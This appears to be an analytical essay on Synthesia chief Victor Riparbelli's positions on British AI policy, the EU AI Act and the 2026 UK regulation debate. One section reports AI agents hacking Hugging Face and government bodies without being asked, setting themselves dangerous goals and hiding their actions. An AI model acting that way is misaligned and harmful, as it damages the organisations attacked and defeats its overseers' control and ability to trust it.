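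Small and medium-sized British businesses can get grants of 20,000 GPU hours per project on the machines, to use within three months, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a notice from UKRI, the national research funding agency. That is enough to keep about nine chips running constantly, and would be worth $100,000 to $133,000 at Riparbelli's prices. Such a grant is useful for developing an early product, but it is less than 1% of the hours he gave for Llama 2. Isambard-AI's chips are newer and faster than the ones in his example, so they do more per hour, but the grant is still too small to train a leading model.

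A few companies can get much more computing time through the Sovereign AI fund, which launched in April 2026, according to Startups Magazine, and can invest £500 million in British AI start-ups. The companies it backs can receive up to 1 million GPU hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That is a third of his Llama 2 figure, worth $5 million to $6.7 million at his prices. This is enough computing to matter to a company like Synthesia, but the fund provides it by picking winners, which Riparbelli had advised against, and it is too new to show whether it chooses start-ups well.

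The UK government may also be moving toward his preferred method. In July 2026 it added a "cloud access call" to the official page for its public computing program, *AI Research Resource* (2026). The call would be close to his proposal if it pays for capacity from commercial providers.

### Public data and public customers

Riparbelli also asked the government to open up anonymized public data on health, transport and climate. He wrote that records from the National Health Service (NHS) could make AI tools for cancer imaging more accurate and so shorten waits for diagnosis. He suggested to the committee that Britain might reserve the data for companies based there. He said AI companies were budgeting tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for training data, so access to NHS records would be a strong reason to stay in Britain.

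This was probably his best idea for attracting companies, since American rivals could not easily copy it. It is also the riskiest for the public. Removing names does not always make a medical record anonymous, because a rare diagnosis combined with an age and a town can identify someone. Patients may also want to know who will profit. In a letter to Sunak shortly before the summit, a group of AI founders had asked for much the same access, but proposed that the data stay in Britain, that companies publish their results openly, and that the private sector not keep all the value, according to Founders Forum Group's *UK's Top AI Founders Recommend 4 Impactful Actions for Government* (2023). Riparbelli, who did not sign the letter, attached no such conditions.

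The government has since pursued a more cautious version of the idea. In January 2025 it backed plans for a National Data Library to make public datasets easier to use. That April, the government and the medical charity Wellcome announced a service costing up to £600 million that would give researchers secure access to NHS data.

Finally, Riparbelli wanted the government to require public services to adopt AI, with specific targets for each department. This would give start-ups a large and dependable customer. Josh Western, the head of a space manufacturing company, made a similar point at the same hearing. He estimated that investors value £1 of government contracts at about £10 and £1 of grants at about 50p, because a contract shows that somebody wants the product.

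A mandate could easily waste money, though. A hospital with a target for using AI might buy software it doesn't need, while one with a target for waiting times would buy AI only if it helped. Riparbelli had told the same committee to regulate outcomes rather than technologies, which would have been good advice for public spending too. The founders who wrote to Sunak suggested that departments begin more safely, by running AI alongside an existing process and comparing the results. The government's January 2025 AI plan was closer to their approach. It urged public bodies to try tools on a small scale and expand the ones that worked, but did not impose the general mandate Riparbelli had requested.

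## His criticism of EU rules and the pressure for a British AI law, 2024 to 2026

After winning the July 2024 election, the Labour government said it would pass a law on the most powerful AI models. A month later, Riparbelli argued on a podcast by UKTN, a British technology news site, that Britain did not have to repeat the European Union's mistakes on AI law. UKTN's *Why the UK must not make the EU’s AI ‘mistakes’* quoted him describing "a big group of politicians who don't know what they're talking about", whose decisions he expected to damage the EU for decades.

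He was criticizing the lawmakers more than any particular rule. He also spoke as though the decisions lay ahead, but the EU had already adopted its AI Act, which entered into force on August 1. Labour's plan covered only the most powerful models, while the EU's law covers AI in almost every industry.

### What the EU AI Act asks of a video generator

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, such as rating citizens on their social behavior. Other uses, such as sorting job applications, are legal but high-risk. These must meet strict requirements on transparency, human oversight and data, according to Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation*. Most other systems face few duties or none.

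The Act's transparency rules cover software for making training videos, though such software is not normally high-risk. The software's maker must put a machine-readable mark in each video so that other software can detect that AI produced it. A customer who publishes a deepfake must tell viewers that it is artificial, with looser rules for art and satire. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes AI-made content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A bank that makes an AI video of its head of sales for staff in Frankfurt might therefore have to label it, even if she approved every word.

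As adopted, the Act's bans applied from February 2025 and these transparency duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. It also proposed giving providers of generators already on sale more time to add the machine-readable marks.

The EU AI Act applies to Synthesia despite Brexit because it covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters. Synthesia says that 95% of the companies in Germany's main share index use its software.

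The Act is closer to Riparbelli's principles than his tone suggests. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses instead of algorithms, and the Act's risk tiers largely do that. He has a better case against the rules for general-purpose models, which impose extra duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set amount of computing. He told MPs that Europeans had discussed limiting model size, but this threshold is not such a limit, because developers may exceed it if they accept the duties.

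### What he told the House of Lords

On November 26, 2024, Riparbelli gave evidence to a House of Lords committee that was examining why British technology companies struggle to grow. He described the obstacles much more specifically than he had seven months earlier, when he told MPs that founders were fleeing Europe.

According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Scaling up* (2024), Riparbelli said Synthesia had trouble finding senior executives in Britain who had run companies with thousands of employees. He also said that London's investors often came from finance and judged young companies by spreadsheet, that the stock exchange had few success stories, and that competition regulators made it hard to sell a large company. As an example, he said the British regulator had blocked Adobe's purchase of the design company Figma, but the companies abandoned the deal after British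 and EU regulators objected. He did not list AI rules among these obstacles.

Lord Knight, a Labour member of the committee, asked whether uncertainty about regulation made investors more reluctant. Riparbelli said that "venture capitalists are in the business of taking risk" and that they accepted this one because the technology was so powerful. He thought the uncertainty mattered more to the people who buy the products. He said Synthesia might have missed out on some attention from viral clips because of its strict content rules, but that large companies now cared about buying from ethical suppliers. He wanted regulation to reflect such efforts.

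He did not explain how it should do so. The law might require every company to obtain consent and moderate content, or regulators might inspect companies with good records less often. Synthesia would gain from either. But if he was right that customers already expect these safeguards, a well-designed law would cost careful companies little, and most of the cost would fall on companies that had skipped them.

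His answer about investors also weakens the claim that regulation drives companies away, since a start-up has less reason to leave if its backers don't mind the legal risk. But he was speaking about uncertainty, and the same investors might still dislike a law that is expensive to comply with. Simon Barratt, who runs a games technology company, disagreed with him at the hearing, saying that uncertainty over the code used to train AI was already hurting investors' confidence. Barratt thought the EU was probably doing best on rules for training data.

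In April, Riparbelli attributed his move to London to the city's academic talent and financial industry. In November, he told the Lords that he had ended up there because he "could not get a visa to the US" and knew people in Britain. By that account, US immigration law had more to do with where he founded his company than technology regulation did.

He left the question of copyright open. At the time, Synthesia trained its products only on recordings it had made itself with paid participants, hundreds of whom it had filmed with 82 cameras in a south London studio. Yet he thought companies could build better products by training on "all the world's data", so Synthesia might one day want looser rules. He said Japan allowed training on publicly available material and that companies, which he did not name, were opening offices there to do it. This was his clearest example of a law moving business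 between countries.

He also compared AI training with Google's mass scanning of books, and said that the rules had changed to allow the scanning because it was so useful. But American courts found it legal under existing law, so the comparison doesn't show that governments should rewrite copyright law for AI. Riparbelli did not ask them to, and said he did not have the answer.

### Whether Brexit "saved the UK economy"

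Riparbelli was much blunter about EU rules in July 2025. "I'm not a Brexiteer," he said in Sifted's *Synthesia CEO Victor Riparbelli* (2025), but in 10 or 15 years Brexit "might turn out to have saved the UK economy" because Britain would not be following "all these stupid regulations". He had recently signed an open letter asking the EU to pause the AI Act, which the EU refused to do. Sifted reported that the letter called the act a "rushed ticking time bomb" that could force some companies to relocate.

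He accepted regulation in principle. In the same interview he described a member of the European Parliament who had come to discuss AI with a briefcase, a stack of papers and no laptop. He said he was "completely fine with people wanting to regulate", but could not respect the opinions of people who didn't understand the subject. The story is poor evidence that the politician didn't understand it, because a person can understand liability law while working from paper.

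Peter Mandelson, then Britain's ambassador in Washington, also said that Britain was benefiting from its freedom from EU regulation after Brexit, according to Bloomberg Government's *UK-US Tech Union Benefits From Brexit, British Ambassador Says* (2025). He was trying to attract American technology companies at the time.

But the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, has assumed that Brexit will leave long-run productivity about 4% lower than it would otherwise have been. For Brexit to have saved the economy, the benefit of avoiding some of the EU's technology rules would have to outweigh that loss. The benefit would go mainly to companies that sell nothing in the EU, because the others have to follow the AI Act for their European customers anyway. Riparbelli qualified his remark heavily, and nobody can check it until the late 2030s, but it looks unlikely to be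 right.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, told a London conference in May 2025 that it is "complete nonsense" that countries must choose between regulation and innovation (Hogg, 2025, *'Complete nonsense' to choose between AI innovation and regulation*). He said "right-size" regulation is good for innovators, investors and the public. His bill would create an AI authority, but it has little chance of becoming law without government support.

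Holmes's argument depends heavily on the word "right-size". Hardly anyone opposes regulation of the right size, and the dispute is about which rules qualify. According to Spence's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, even Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's lead author, thinks it goes further than necessary in places. But Holmes is right that a lack of rules also causes problems. Centre Think Tank warned that investors and developers could lose trust in Britain if companies don't know what the law will require. Riparbelli's evidence about customers who prefer ethical suppliers also supports Holmes.

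There is little evidence on whether the EU Act has caused companies or investment to move. The open letter predicted that some companies would leave, but its signatories wanted the law delayed, so their prediction is weak evidence. Many of the Act's main duties had not yet begun to apply, so their effects would have been hard to measure.

Synthesia was expanding in the EU. It already had offices in Munich and Amsterdam and was opening one in Paris. Riparbelli discussed the expansion in *Victor Riparbelli*, an interview with GV, the venture capital firm that led the January 2026 investment round valuing Synthesia at $4 billion. He said that EU regulation "can feel like sand in the machine" but that Europe's attitude to business was changing, and he praised a plan for a single European company structure. The expansion suggests that, for Synthesia, the European market is worth the burden of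 the rules. One company's sales offices are not conclusive evidence of the effect of EU rules on AI companies, since a company may sell where its customers are and do its research elsewhere.

Those costs may rise. Riparbelli told GV that he expects customers to use a Synthesia product to interview job candidates. The Act treats AI that evaluates candidates as high-risk, so the product would probably face much stricter legal requirements than a training video does.

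By June 2026 Synthesia was helping to put part of the Act into practice. In the company's *Victor Riparbelli attends G7 AI lunch in Évian* (2026), Riparbelli said it had spent months working with the European AI Office to make a code of practice for labeling AI-generated content "workable", and had become the first European company to sign it. He evidently found labeling rules tolerable. In the same statement he complained that "we spend too much energy thinking about the worst case".

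### "Sci-fi" fears and the incidents of 2026

The government repeatedly delayed its AI bill, and Centre Think Tank attributed part of the delay to its reluctance to diverge from the Trump administration. Ministers had still not introduced the bill by September 2026, according to Heaton (2026) in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*.

That month the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both houses of Parliament, called for a much broader law than Labour had planned. It wanted a single AI regulator with the power to punish companies. The law would ban some uses, require advance approval for some high-risk systems, and set lighter rules for low-risk AI. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) pointed out that regulators could not test AI systems before release or stop dangerous ones. Developers dealt with the AI Security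 Institute only voluntarily.

Two days later, Synthesia criticized the growing pressure for stricter rules through its policy chief, Alexandru Voica. Riparbelli is not known to have repeated Voica's words. Voica said some people in Silicon Valley believed AI was out of control, but that there was "no evidence" for it. He called them "amazing sci-fi writers" with skilled lobbyists, according to Koopman (2026), in *British AI firm Synthesia warns 'sci-fi' fears risk choking UK tech*. The week before, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had resigned, accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives".

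However, there was evidence from July, when AI agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A United Nations scientific panel studied the case and found that agents given a seemingly harmless task could set themselves dangerous goals, organize into hierarchies and try to hide what they had done (Wright, 2026, *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*). The attack happened two months before Voica's remarks, though the panel published its findings five days after them.

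More reports followed, adding to the pressure on British ministers to legislate. By early October, they included reports of cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada by agents that American laboratories had built, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

Voica was right if he meant only that humans have not lost control of AI altogether, since developers can still shut their systems down. But an agent that breaks into a government website without anyone asking it to is out of its developer's control for as long as the attack lasts. Such an attack is also some evidence that more capable agents could do worse.

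The British government's AI Security Institute now takes that possibility seriously. In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, it said that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, a judgment it called "highly uncertain". Burnham read the passage to MPs on November 30, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Voica could not have known about the letter in September, but it is hard to dismiss the institute's experts as science-fiction writers from Silicon Valley.

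### The burden on ordinary businesses

Voica made a better argument about who would bear the burden. He said a British company that adds an AI model to its customer service could face "additional approval processes, liability questions and technical restrictions" because of rules meant for catastrophic risks. This could easily happen if lawmakers define a dangerous model by its capabilities, because the technology improves so quickly that ordinary products will soon contain models that meet the definition. A small retailer with a chatbot might then need lawyers to find out whether it had any obligations.

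The Joint Committee on Human Rights had tried to avoid this by proposing lighter duties for low-risk systems and no "unjustified burdens" on business. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also says that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the companies that use their systems. Those companies often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. If the retailer's chatbot treats customers unfairly because of a flaw in the model, the retailer may have to answer for a system it did not design and cannot inspect. A law that made the developer responsible could leave the retailer better off.

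The committee's report discussed sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places. Riparbelli has long said that lawmakers should concentrate on known harms like these. Voica's objection to catastrophic fears therefore does not apply to most of the committee's case, though his concern about paperwork still applies to a law as broad as the one the committee wants. The opposite is true of Labour's original plan, which was more directly concerned with extreme risks. It would have placed duties on the developers of the most powerful models and might have placed none on the retailer.

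### The government's response

Ministers have not yet committed to either version. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese. He argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, partly because copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

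Copyright law would be a poor safety measure even if Narayan were right, because it does not make a model safer and a developer can train abroad. When the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image generator, it dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

On October 12, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary", but did not announce an AI bill. Burnham gave a stronger warning on November 30, saying the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI might improve itself without human control. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), he wanted countries to agree that humans must be able to intervene when AI goes wrong, that developers must report incidents, that independent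 experts must check their work, and that AI must serve the public good. He planned to pursue this through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and to chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

An international agreement would address part of the concern about competitiveness, because British companies would not be alone in following the rules, but it will be difficult to get. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that Donald Trump said at the United Nations in September, hours before Burnham called for global standards, that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence.

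Burnham's proposals mostly concern companies that develop advanced AI, so they would probably not burden the businesses Voica described. The human rights committee's broader bill might, but the government has not said whether it accepts the idea. On December 1, campaigners complained in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that the government had missed its November 14 deadline to reply.
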